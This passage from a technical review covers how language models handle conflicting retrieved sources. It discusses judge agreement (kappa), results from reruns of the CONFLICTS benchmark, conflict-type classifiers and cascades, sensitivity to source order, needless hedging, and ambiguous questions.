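The human study by Mishra and colleagues shows how to calculate kappa. Four people produced 650 reviews of answers from two small models, and a panel of three language models judged the same answers. The people decided that the behaviour was right in 432 reviews, and the panel did so in 462. Both said yes in 364 cases and no in 120, so they agreed in 484 cases, or 74.5%. If the people and the panel had each kept their own totals of yes and no verdicts but assigned them at random, they would have agreed 56.9% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.745 − 0.569) ÷ (1 − 0.569), which is 0.41.

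People don't fully agree about behaviour either. On the 300 answers that two people reviewed, they gave the same verdict 85.3% of the time (kappa 0.67). That is a realistic target for a judge, and the panel fell well short of it. On questions of fact, the panel agreed with human reviewers as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.78 for grounding and 0.79 for recall, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 between reviewers.

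The results for behaviour vary by conflict type:

| Conflict type | Kappa between two people | Kappa between people and the judges |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 0.714 | 0.325 |
| Complementary information | 0.536 | 0.279 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 0.725 | 0.641 |
| Outdated information | 0.505 | 0.338 |
| Misinformation | 0.725 | 0.149 |

The judges came close to people only on conflicting opinions. They were too lenient on complementary information, approving 112 of 130 answers while people approved 82. They did worst on misinformation, where people agreed with each other but the judges agreed with them only 58% of the time, wrongly approving some answers and wrongly rejecting others. This may be partly because the judge is instructed to ignore factual correctness but must also check whether the answer disregards inaccurate sources, which is hard to do without considering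 which source is inaccurate.

Adding judges barely helped. The panel's vote had a kappa of 0.407, and its strongest member, Qwen3.5-397B, had 0.405 alone. That model's vote also outweighed the other two combined, so they could overrule it only when it was less confident. A builder who can afford three judges would probably gain more from using the best one and having people check a sample of its verdicts.

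Khatri and colleagues reran part of the CONFLICTS experiment in October 2026 and checked their judge against two annotators on 100 answers. The judge matched the annotators' combined verdict 92% of the time, slightly better than the 89% in the original study. But the kappa was only 0.46, because 90% of the answers were good and a judge that approved every answer would have done almost as well. The two annotators agreed with each other 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67.

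Cattan and colleagues reported no kappa for the 89% agreement between their judge and people. If the judge and the people each approved about 66% of the answers, close to Gemini's adherence score, kappa would be about 0.76. If both approved 90%, it would be about 0.39. The published percentages therefore don't show whether the original judge was better or worse than the one in the rerun.

### Why one model scored 65.7% and then 87.9%

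In the rerun, Khatri and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same plain prompt as in the original study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the judge. Adherence was 87.9%, compared with 65.7% in 2025. The studies differ in several other ways, so the higher score may not mean that the model had learned to handle conflicts.

The rerun used 406 queries instead of 458, because the other 52 were set aside for choosing settings. This can't explain much of the gap. Even if all 52 had been failures in the original study, leaving them out would have raised the 65.7% only to about 74%.

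Google may also have changed the model between the studies, since it runs on the company's servers, but there is little sign that it got better at this kind of task. Its accuracy at identifying the conflict type was 65.3% in the original study and 60.7% when Khatri and colleagues repeated the test. Answer recall hardly changed, from 92.1% in the original to between 90.6% and 93.1% across the conditions of the rerun.

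That leaves the judge prompt as the most likely cause. The original paper doesn't include its adherence prompts, so Khatri and colleagues wrote new ones, with one good and one bad example for each type. They say their judge rates answers higher. The scores by type also suggest a different standard rather than a general improvement. On conflicting opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 36.2% in the original study with its thinking mode on and 82.4% in the rerun with it off. On outdated information, its scores were close, at 74.2% in the original study, which also counts the five misinformation queries, and 72.7% in the rerun. The new judge seems to accept many summaries of contested topics that the old one would have rejected as one-sided.

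This is still an inference. To confirm it, someone would have to score the same answers with both prompts. The rerun's answers are public, so only the original prompts are missing.

### Which comparisons are safe

The two adherence figures are not evidence of progress over time, and neither is a reliable estimate of how often Gemini 2.5 Flash handles conflicts well. They are also not comparable with the behaviour scores from CATS, which come from different questions, different judges and a different prompt. Recall and grounding scores are more stable where the definitions match, because judges agree with people about them. The definitions of recall differ between CONFLICTS and CATS, so an answer that mentions the right number among several can pass the recall test in CONFLICTS and fail the one in CATS.

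Comparisons within a study are much safer if the queries, judge and judge prompt stay the same. The safest comparison is between two prompts for the same model. Comparing different models is a little riskier, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge in both CONFLICTS studies and language models may favour their own answers. If they do, Gemini's scores would be too high relative to those of GPT-4o, which the original study also tested.

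Small differences need a second judge. With 406 queries, Khatri and colleagues treat differences in classification accuracy of less than about five points as ties. In their tests, telling the model a predicted conflict type raised adherence by 3.7 points when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, but not when the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash was. Giving the model the gold type clearly improved adherence under both judges, so that result deserves more confidence. The newer judge agreed with the human verdicts less often, on 87% of the 100 answers compared with 92% for the older one.

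A builder therefore needs to store the answers along with the scores. When the judge or its prompt changes, the builder can rescore the old answers and compare them with new ones under the same judge, so that a change in score reflects a change in the system. The sample that people check should include enough answers for each type of conflict, and enough bad answers, to show whether the judge can detect failures.

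## Telling which kind of disagreement is present

A system has to identify the conflict type from the retrieved pages before it can follow the expected behaviour for that type. Cattan and colleagues treat this classification as a separate task. The model receives the query and search results in the same form as when it writes an answer. The prompt includes a definition and an example of each of the five conflict types, and the model must choose exactly one and briefly explain its choice.

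In 2025, Cattan and colleagues tested five models this way. Qwen 2.5 72B chose the right type for 53.1% of queries, Gemma 3 27B for 53.9%, GPT-4o for 59.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash for 60.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 65.3%. A program that always answered "no conflict", the most common type, would have scored 35%.

People don't always agree on the type either. Mishra and colleagues had two reviewers check the conflict type of each of their 943 training and validation examples, and the reviewers chose the same type 83.5% of the time (kappa 0.77). This probably overstates how well people agree independently, since both reviewers could see a label suggested by a panel of language models. At least one reviewer changed that label in 171 cases. Agreement was higher, at 94.8%, when the team screened candidates for its test set, but the second reviewer could read the first one's complete review. Only some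 of these examples come from CONFLICTS, so the figures are a rough guide, but they suggest that a classifier can't be expected to get close to 100% accuracy.

### Results from October 2026

Khatri and colleagues repeated the test with the original prompt on 406 of the queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest Flash model available to them, got 70.0% right, almost nine points more than the 61.3% Gemini 2.5 Flash got on the same queries. Comparing 70.0% with the 65.3% published in 2025 would understate the gain.

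More thinking did not help. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0% at its lowest thinking level and 66.7% at its default level, a statistically significant drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% with thinking off and 57.9% with it on, a drop that could be due to chance. Thinking also raised its cost from $1.66 to $6.04 per thousand queries and its average response time from 1.6 to 9.6 seconds. A builder should therefore start with the lowest setting and pay for more thinking only if a test shows a benefit.

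Khatri and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether this step needs a language model that writes text. They tested 11 decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, from seven providers. According to *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), a decision model needs only one pass through the network, while a model that writes a reply needs another pass for each token. A decision model's output also needs no parsing, because it can only be one of the options.

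The decision models chose the right type for 50.0% to 67.0% of queries, with a median of 62.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash was significantly more accurate than eight of them. The other three, Liquid AI's d1 Ultra, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, trailed it by 3.0 to 3.7 points, which is too little to establish a difference with 406 queries. Two of the 11 decision models were free at the time, and the rest cost $0.04 to $0.41 per thousand queries, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The decision models took 0.26 to 0.72 seconds per query, compared with 2.2 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

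These scores are low for decision models. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested TypeSafe AI's Jev, the first model of this kind, on 37 datasets. Jev judged whether film reviews were positive with 96.5% accuracy and identified languages with 99.6%. They found it strongest when the decision depends on the gist of a short text. Classifying a conflict requires comparing nine or ten pages, and Jev 1.13 scored 61.8% on that task.

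### Types that models mix up

Khatri and colleagues report an F1 score for each type. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's uses of a label that are right, with recall, the share of queries of that type that the model labels correctly:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 38 of the 55 outdated queries correctly, a recall of 69.1%. Its F1 of 66.1% implies that it used the label 60 times, so its precision was 38 out of 60, or 63.3%. A model can't get a high F1 by applying a label to everything, because its precision would be low.

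| F1 (%) | Conflicting opinions | No conflict | Complementary information | Outdated information | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.1 | 71.8 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 25.0 |
| d1 Ultra | 78.2 | 69.2 | 57.3 | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 76.4 | 67.5 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 63.7 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 72.5 | 64.0 | 62.7 | 65.0 | 10.2 |
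| Classify-1 (ScaleDown) | 57.3 | 60.0 | 42.3 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

The misinformation scores mean little because the test set has only four such queries. Even so, seven of the 11 decision models didn't label any of the four correctly. (A later section describes a larger test with planted false sources.)

Models also report conflicts that aren't there. Of 96 queries whose sources agree, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 25.0% as some type of conflict, and the decision models labeled between 16.7% and 58.3% that way. Some decision models chose misinformation too often. Jev 1.13 did so for 17.7% of the 96 queries, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

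Complementary information is hard to tell apart from conflicting opinions, and the annotators had trouble with it too. The wording of the question helps only a little. Mishra and colleagues' test set includes 137 queries from ConflictingQA, a collection of contested yes/no questions. Based on the pages retrieved for them, 73 count as conflicting opinions and 53 as complementary information. A classifier that labeled every debatable question as conflicting opinions would get more than a third of these queries wrong.

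*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher accuracy, 74.3%, but on a different task. Its classifier labels each pair of documents as having no conflict, a factual conflict, a temporal conflict or a conflict of opinion. There is no label for complementary information, so the task omits the distinction that other models have trouble making. The 74.3% was also measured on documents into which GPT-4o had written the conflicts. On documents for naturally ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, accuracy fell to 65.7%.

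Opinion was the hardest type for this classifier, with an F1 of 68.5%, but in CONFLICTS it was the easiest for both Gemini models and nine of the 11 decision models. One possible reason is that a full page of search results can show sources grouped into two opposing sides, while a pair of documents may show only two different statements.

Detecting that sources conflict is easier than identifying why. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate conflicting inputs from consistent ones using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which are the numbers the model computes while reading. For most types of conflict, the classifier reached an AUC above 0.85. (AUC is the probability that it ranks a random conflicting input above a random consistent one, so 0.5 is chance.) But when Llama itself had to find the correct answer despite a conflict, it succeeded less than 30% of the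 time. The classifier needs access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with models available only through an API.

### Why yes/no questions made classification worse

Splitting the choice into simpler questions seems natural, since the five types follow from a few distinctions. In the yes/no version mentioned earlier, Khatri and colleagues asked whether the answers differ, whether they could all be correct, whether the topic is contested, whether some answers are outdated and whether some are wrong. A program then combined the probabilities:

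- P(no conflict) = 1 − P(differ)
- P(complementary) = P(differ) × P(compatible)
- The remaining probability, P(differ) × (1 − P(compatible)), goes to the other three types in proportion to their own "yes" probabilities.

All 11 models became significantly less accurate, by 10 to 24 points. GPT-6 Luna Decisions fell the furthest, from 66.3% to 42.1%.

Jev 1.13, for example, gave contested queries an average P(compatible) of 0.69. If a query has that P(compatible) and a P(differ) of 0.90, no conflict gets 0.10, complementary information gets 0.90 × 0.69 = 0.62, and the other three types share 0.90 × 0.31 = 0.28. Conflicting opinions then can't score highest, even if the model is certain that the topic is contested. Under these formulas, complementary information scores higher than each of those three types whenever P(compatible) is above 0.5. As a result, Jev labeled 89 of the 102 contested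 test queries as complementary, and its F1 for conflicting opinions dropped from 72.5% to 3.8%.

Jev's answers to the question about contested topics separated the two types fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83 on the development set, but the program used them only to divide the probability left after it had assigned complementary information its share. If the program asks that question first and P(contested) is 0.80 in the same example, conflicting opinions gets 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and complementary information gets 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.69 = 0.12. This order brought Jev back to 63.5%, about the same as with the direct question. But Khatri and colleagues had chosen the order by looking at Jev's mistakes, and four of the other models did significantly worse with it than with the direct question.

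Separate yes/no answers can also be inconsistent with one another. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gave Jev 160 items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. When Jev was asked about each label separately, the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Putting all the questions in one request made no difference. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 didn't make them match those from a direct choice, where the model weighs the labels against one another instead of judging each alone. On CONFLICTS, Jev's average "yes" probability for the misinformation question was above 0.5 for all five types, including no conflict.

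Khatri and colleagues did not tune the yes/no questions for each model, so a builder with enough labelled examples might get better results from them. Deußer and colleagues raised Jev's F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 on a dataset of unfair contract terms by adjusting the cut-offs for "yes". But every question needs its own cut-off, and the direct choice works without tuning.

### Sending uncertain queries to a stronger model

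A decision model's probabilities can show which of its answers need a second look. Khatri and colleagues built a cascade, in which a cheap model handles every query and a stronger one replaces its least certain answers. They ranked the queries by the probability the decision model assigned to its chosen type of disagreement, then sent the lowest quarter to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Decision model | Accuracy alone (%) | Least certain quarter sent on (%) | Random quarter sent on (%) | Cost compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash alone |
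|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 Ultra | 67.0 | 70.9 | 67.7 | 31% |
| Decider v1.2 | 66.7 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 66.3 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 37% |
| Jev 1.13 | 61.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 | 30% |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 58.1 | 66.0 | 61.1 | 29% |
| Classify-1 | 50.0 | 56.4 | 55.0 | 31% |

Eight of the 11 cascades were statistically tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash's 70.0%, at 25% to 37% of its cost. With Decider v1.2, for example, a thousand queries cost about $1 instead of $3.65. A test of this size could miss a drop of a few points, so a tie doesn't rule out a small loss.

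The random column shows whether a model's confidence is useful. GPT-6 Luna Decisions is among the most accurate decision models, but sending its least certain queries to the stronger model worked no better than sending random ones. Someone who picks a model by accuracy alone could build a cascade that wastes most of its calls to the stronger model.

A model's confidence can be useful even when it is poorly calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for instance, the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Microsoft's Decision-1 had the worst calibration of the 11 models, yet its confidence was the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. That is enough for a cascade that always sends on the quarter of queries with the lowest confidence. A cascade that uses a fixed threshold, such as sending on every query below 0.7, needs calibrated probabilities.

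Wang and colleagues use such a fixed rule. A small classifier checks each pair of documents for a conflict, and pairs it classifies with a confidence below 0.7 go to a language model. This cut costs by 62%, but accuracy at detecting conflicts rose only from 89.2% with the classifier alone to 90.8% with the combination, compared with 95.1% for the language model alone. The classifier must have made many of its mistakes with a confidence of 0.7 or higher. Checking pairs also scales badly, since five documents make 10 pairs and ten make 45.

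A cascade lowers the average waiting time but not the longest. With Decider v1.2, most queries would take about 0.4 seconds. The quarter sent on to Gemini 3.8 Flash would take about 2.6 seconds, slightly longer than if they had gone there directly.

### When the order of the sources changes the label

The label a model gives a disagreement sometimes depends on the order of the search results, even though the reasons for the disagreement don't. When Khatri and colleagues shuffled the results, the decision models changed their label on between 5.4% and 42.1% of queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its label on 9.4%. Removing the publication dates had no measurable effect on accuracy, a result discussed in a later section.

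Some of these changes are noise, because several models sometimes give different labels for identical input. Liquid AI's smaller model, d1, changed 15.5% of its labels after a shuffle, but it changed 9.4% when the input stayed the same. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave identical labels on a repeat run and changed 17.9% after a shuffle, so the new order caused all of its changes. Baseten's Mammoth-1 changed the fewest labels after a shuffle, at 5.4%, and Classify-1 changed the most, at 42.1%.

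Shuffling the pages rarely affected overall accuracy, because about as many labels became right as became wrong. Only GPT-6 Luna Decisions got significantly worse, by about five points. Users could still notice the inconsistency. If a search returns the same ten pages in a different order the next day, a model that had combined them into one answer might now present them as a debate.

Yang and colleagues found a related effect in summaries. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised sources about different things with the same name, the first source accounted for an estimated 69% of the sources' total contribution, although an equal share would have been about a third. All seven models they tested favoured the first source. Randomly reordering the sources did not solve the problem, because whichever came first then had the advantage.

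### Choosing a classifier

The published rankings are reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, but the final choice should be tested on the system's own queries and retrieved pages. CONFLICTS has an unusual mix of types of disagreement. The classifiers differ most on outdated information, where F1 ranges from 27.5% to 72.7%, so a news service and an encyclopedia could reasonably choose different models.

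Two people should label the test queries independently, since how often they agree shows what accuracy is realistic. The sample also has to be large enough, because the margin of error on an accuracy of about 65% is nearly five points either way with 406 queries and about nine with 100. Running every candidate on the same queries makes smaller differences between them easier to detect.

Some mistakes in identifying the type of disagreement affect the answer more than others, so counting them all equally would be misleading. No conflict, outdated information and misinformation all call for a single answer, so a system that confuses two of them may still answer correctly. Mistaking no conflict for conflicting opinions is worse, because the system then presents a settled question as a debate. A table of true types against predicted types shows how often each mistake occurs.

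If the builder plans a cascade, the test should compare passing the least certain queries to the next stage with passing the same number chosen at random. To measure sensitivity to order, the builder can run each query twice unchanged and once with the order shuffled, then compare how often the output changes between the identical runs with how often it changes after shuffling. The test inputs should be as long as the real ones. Jev accepts up to 32,000 tokens, which is enough for ten short extracts but may not be for ten full pages.

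Providers can change hosted models without notice, and some don't offer a fixed version. The labelled queries are therefore worth keeping so that the builder can repeat the test whenever the classifier's labels start to shift.

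## Answering when sources agree or complement each other

When a system has identified the conflict type as no conflict or complementary information, its answer shouldn't describe a dispute. These two types cover 276 of the 458 queries in CONFLICTS, or 60%. Models tend to add doubts and alternatives when the sources agree, and to leave out correct answers when the sources complement each other.

### A direct answer from sources that agree

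When sources don't conflict, Cattan and colleagues expect the model to answer clearly, without presenting alternative viewpoints or expressing uncertainty. The sources rarely match word for word, so the model has to ignore two kinds of difference between them.

Some pages don't answer the question, so they can't contradict the pages that do. The search probably returned the page about the Titanic's stop at Queenstown and the one about good peaches from California because they share words with their queries. It helps to ask what question each page would answer. The Queenstown page answers "Where was the Titanic on 11 April?", and the California page answers "Where can I find good peaches?"

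Some pages differ only in detail, as when one gives the Titanic's full sailing date and another gives only the month. The model should give the full date. If one page gave 10 April and another gave 12 April, they would disagree, because neither date includes the other.

Here are two invented answers to the Titanic query, with italics for the words that make the difference. The first is poor:

> Sources differ on when the Titanic set sail. One gives 10 April 1912, another gives only April 1912, and a third mentions 11 April.

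The second is good:

> The Titanic set sail from Southampton *on 10 April 1912*.

The poor answer, like the *Prison Break* answer with two release dates, could pass the tests for grounding and answer recall. But it would make a reader think that nobody is sure of the date.

A direct answer can still include doubt that comes from the sources. If every source calls a figure an estimate, the answer should too. Hedging is doubt that the model adds when the sources support one clear answer.

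### Why a warning about conflict can create doubt

Cattan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its thinking mode, with four prompts. The plain prompt doesn't mention conflict. With the two-step prompt, the model first predicts the conflict type, then answers with a description of that type in its prompt. With the one-step prompt, it reads the definitions of all five types, then picks one and answers in one step. The oracle prompt includes the gold conflict type.

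| Prompt | Adherence, no conflict (%) | Adherence, complementary information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 78.4 | 83.3 |
| Predicts the type first | 74.7 | 83.3 |
| Reads all five definitions | 71.0 | 78.1 |
| Oracle condition | 90.1 | 94.7 |

When the sources agreed, the model did worse if it first had to think about conflict. The drop from 78.4% to 74.7% is about six answers out of 161 and could be chance, while the drop to 71.0% is about twelve. Cattan and colleagues read 40 of the model's failed answers, covering several conflict types. When the sources didn't conflict, the model had often expressed uncertainty or mentioned several possible answers.

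Wrong labels probably explain part of the drop. If the model predicts a conflict where there is none, it is then prompted to write about one. As the previous section described, even the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash reports a conflict for a quarter of the queries whose sources agree. If Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same, and answered the correctly labelled queries as well as in the oracle condition, those queries would contribute 0.75 × 90.1 = 67.6 of the 74.7 points. The mislabelled quarter would contribute the other 7.1, so fewer than 30% of those answers would be good. This rough estimate suggests that wrongly predicting a conflict usually leads to a bad answer.

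The definitions may also suggest a dispute, since four of the five describe sources that give different answers. Cattan and colleagues didn't test this separately, but a result from Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, is consistent with it. They instructed Qwen3 235B to look for ambiguity in questions about a passage of text and to list each interpretation with its answer. On questions with only one right answer, the model listed nearly two answers on average. It included the right answer 80.8% of the time, but only 42.1% of the answers it listed were right.

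A warning can even lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Liu and colleagues used ConflictScore to find disputed claims in models' answers, then had the models answer again with that feedback. When asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, one model first chose the correct answer, that only importing and selling it are illegal. After the feedback it switched, because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing was illegal too. Across four models, 23 of 744 correct answers became wrong with the feedback. The feedback corrected more answers than it made wrong, and a later section discusses whether such warnings help overall.

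Builders can at least avoid announcing a conflict when they have no reason to. In the rerun by Khatri and colleagues, the line that gave the model the conflict type always began "TYPE OF KNOWLEDGE CONFLICT IN THE SEARCH RESULTS", even when the type was no conflict. Builders could instead tell the model that the sources agree and that it should give one direct answer. Nobody has measured how much this would help, and it can't prevent every failure, since about one answer in ten still failed in the oracle condition.

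The rerun also makes the problem look smaller. Khatri and colleagues report adherence separately for contested and outdated queries, and subtracting those from the totals leaves 249 queries. All but four of these involve either no conflict or complementary information. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off scored 93.6% on the 249 queries with the plain prompt and 96.4% when given the gold type. The rerun's judge was generally more lenient, and for the no-conflict type it relied on examples that Khatri and colleagues wrote. The measured rate of hedging therefore depends a lot on whether the judge treats an extra detail as harmless.

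### Measuring needless hedging

The easiest way to measure hedging is to count phrases that express doubt. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes a program that does this for answers on settled and controversial topics. The test is based on the assumption that a well-calibrated model hedges at least 67% of the time on controversial topics, so a high count is good on those topics but bad on settled ones. Counting phrases also misses answers that hedge by listing alternatives without expressing doubt, such as "The ship sailed on 10 April 1912 or 11 April 1912."

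An LLM judge can catch such lists, but it needs a narrow definition of hedging. The judge prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) defines hedging as opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, and the paper also uses a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). By this definition, an answer that recommends vaccination and correctly names the people who should avoid it would count as hedged. A builder should therefore use such a judge only for queries whose sources support one clear answer, and give the judge that answer.

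In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedging was a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and 36% of the hedged answers were right. The presence or strength of a hedge separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

Banning all hedges would remove useful information. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) compares how certain two models sounded when they made claims from memory with how often they were right. The Qwen model was right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 41.7% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". The Llama model's figures were 70.9%, 51.2% and 30.0%. A reader used to this pattern would think "possibly 10 April 1912" was probably wrong, even if every retrieved page gave that date.

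A builder should therefore track the share of answers with a hedge separately for cases where the sources agree and cases where the evidence is weak or disputed. The first rate should be close to zero, and the second should stay high. A single overall rate could fall because the model has stopped hedging when the answer really is uncertain.

### Naming what the answers depend on

When sources complement each other, the model has to explain how several different answers can all be right. It can do this by finding the dimension on which they vary and attaching each answer to its place on that dimension. For the biggest airport, the dimension is the measure of size. A poor answer leaves it out:

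> *The biggest airport in the world* is King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia.

A good answer names it:

> King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the biggest airport *by land area*, and Hartsfield-Jackson in Atlanta is the biggest *by passenger numbers*.

The poor answer is true if "biggest" refers to land area, but nothing in it shows that the question had another reading.

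An answer that mentions both airports should say that King Fahd is the biggest by land area and Atlanta by passenger numbers. "Some say King Fahd is the biggest. However, others say Atlanta" makes a difference in measurement sound like a difference of opinion, and "however" suggests that the second claim counts against the first. Stating the measures makes "some say" and "however" unnecessary. If a draft still needs "however" to join its answers, the model may not have identified how they differ, or the sources may really conflict.

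Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort ambiguous questions by what they leave open, and their list can help a model find the dimension:

- time, as in "Who was the president?"
- identity, when several people or things share a name
- version, as in "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014
- scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could call for a continent, a front or a single battle
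- meaning, when a phrase can be understood in more than one way
- place, as when a television series starts on different dates in the United States and Britain

The airport query fits best under meaning. Su and Cardie compared explanations from ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with human explanations. The models gave shared names as the reason too often and scope too rarely, so a prompt that uses this list should include an example of scope.

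Each answer also needs its own citation. Shaier, Kobren and Ogren (2024), in *Adaptive Question Answering*, made giving several valid answers with a citation for each a separate task, because earlier work had either covered several answers without citations or provided citations for only one. With separate citations, a reader can check the land-area claim without reading the pages about passengers.

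### Why correct answers go missing

With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the expected behaviour on 83.3% of the complementary queries. Predicting the type first left this figure unchanged, although it may have improved some answers and spoiled as many others. The oracle condition raised it to 94.7%, so the model can usually write a combined answer when it knows that one is needed. Its most common mistake was to give one correct answer and omit the rest. (Omitting one side of a real dispute is a related failure, which the next section covers.)

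Models often settle on the most prominent reading of an ambiguous request. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked through conversations in which GPT-5.4 handled such requests and found that it tended to assume the American version of something over the British one, or a film over a radio programme. Models rarely mention such assumptions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%) to questions with missing context stated what the model had assumed or noted that something was missing.

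Models can fail in this way even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. When Su and Cardie asked models directly whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models retrieved pages didn't improve this. It mainly made them more likely to call a question clear, perhaps because a page with an answer makes the question look answerable. Retrieving pages for only one reading of a question can therefore keep the model from noticing the others.

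Pushing a model to cover every reading brings back the problem of needless alternatives. Saparina and Lapata trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, with rewards for complete lists on ambiguous questions and penalties for extra answers on clear ones. The trained model gave every correct answer for 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 45.5% for the same model with prompting alone. But on questions with one right answer, only 40.7% of the answers it listed were right. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, 70.6% of the answers listed for clear questions were right, but the lists were complete for only 20.3% of the ambiguous ones. A test set for complementary information should therefore include clear questions, or a model that lists alternatives for everything will look like an improvement.

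### When to ask the user instead

A clarifying question such as "Do you mean by area or by passengers?" would avoid listing readings the user doesn't care about, but it delays the answer, and models often ask badly. Dutta and colleagues tested this with 1,142 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, which they expanded into 3,649 versions, each with one intended reading. A simulated user revealed that reading only when GPT-5.4 asked about it or got it wrong. The table gives averages per conversation, except in the last column. Irrelevant questions count for more late in a conversation.

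| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these faults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8 |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6 |
| Tuned prompt | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5 |

Simply telling the model to ask questions cut wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but it more than doubled the length of the conversation and led to many repeated questions. The model sometimes asked the user to confirm something it had already inferred correctly, or split one point into increasingly narrow questions. The tuned prompt, based on a review of recurring mistakes in 600 conversations, worked better than either extreme.

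The simulation probably understates the drawbacks of guessing. The simulated user always noticed a wrong assumption and corrected it, whereas someone who asks about the biggest airport may not know there are two candidates. Dutta and colleagues also left out combined answers because they considered each answer in a list to be just another assumption. That makes sense if the user has one reading in mind, but it overlooks users who haven't realised that their question has several.

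Saparina and Lapata compared their model, which lists each reading with its answer, with ACT, a system trained to ask clarifying questions. Their model's answers were on average 83.0% similar to the correct ones, compared with 75.1% for ACT. The two systems used different underlying models, so the gap doesn't come from the format alone. The result does show that a single reply can match a longer exchange when there are only a few readings. Saparina and Lapata allowed for at most five readings and suggest that asking for clarification may suit questions with more.

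Questions also change how carefully people check the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Some of its answers broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one.

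People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing an answer, while the others spent 81. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They accepted 60% when the error was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They also accepted more of the correct answers, which did reflect their preferences. Zheng and colleagues studied personal choices, but the risk probably carries over to factual queries. For example, a user who has just specified "by passenger numbers" may be less likely to check whether the figure is current.

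When complementary sources answer different readings of a factual question, the model should usually combine them in one answer rather than ask the user which reading they meant. The model already has the pages, two or three readings fit into a few sentences, and the user learns that the question was ambiguous. Asking makes more sense when there are too many readings to list, when each would need a long answer, or when the system is about to act on the user's behalf.

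One question in the tests by Liu and colleagues was "What is the biggest university in the country?" The retrieved pages named the University of Phoenix by total enrolment, including online students, and universities such as the University of Central Florida by in-person or undergraduate enrolment. The question also doesn't specify a country. To give the user a useful answer right away, a model could say that it is assuming the United States, give the answer for each measure, and invite the user to name another country.

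A builder who lets a model ask clarifying questions should measure when it asks as well as how often. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering in 84.0% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods that asked about equally often differed widely in how well they chose. The models that Su and Cardie tested often called clear questions ambiguous, especially without retrieved pages, so asking whenever the model sees an ambiguity would bother many users with unnecessary questions. Checking for ambiguity after retrieval reduces these false alarms but doesn't help the model find the ambiguities it misses.

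## Answering when sources hold opposing views

When sources hold opposing views, a good answer presents each view separately and shows how they conflict. The word "however" is appropriate here, unlike in the example of the two airports, because each claim counts against the other. Nachshoni and colleagues recommend this kind of contrast so that the reader can see the conflict.

### What a neutral summary has to contain

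Wan and colleagues give an example of two news pages about whether aspartame is linked to cancer. One covers a large observational study in which people who consumed a lot of artificial sweeteners had a 13% higher risk of cancer. It quotes the biologist Philip Landrigan, who thinks the study confirms strong evidence from animals. The other reports that the World Health Organization's cancer agency was about to list aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It quotes the International Sweeteners Association, which says the agency relies on "widely discredited research". The page also notes that an observational study could not prove that aspartame had caused the extra cancers.

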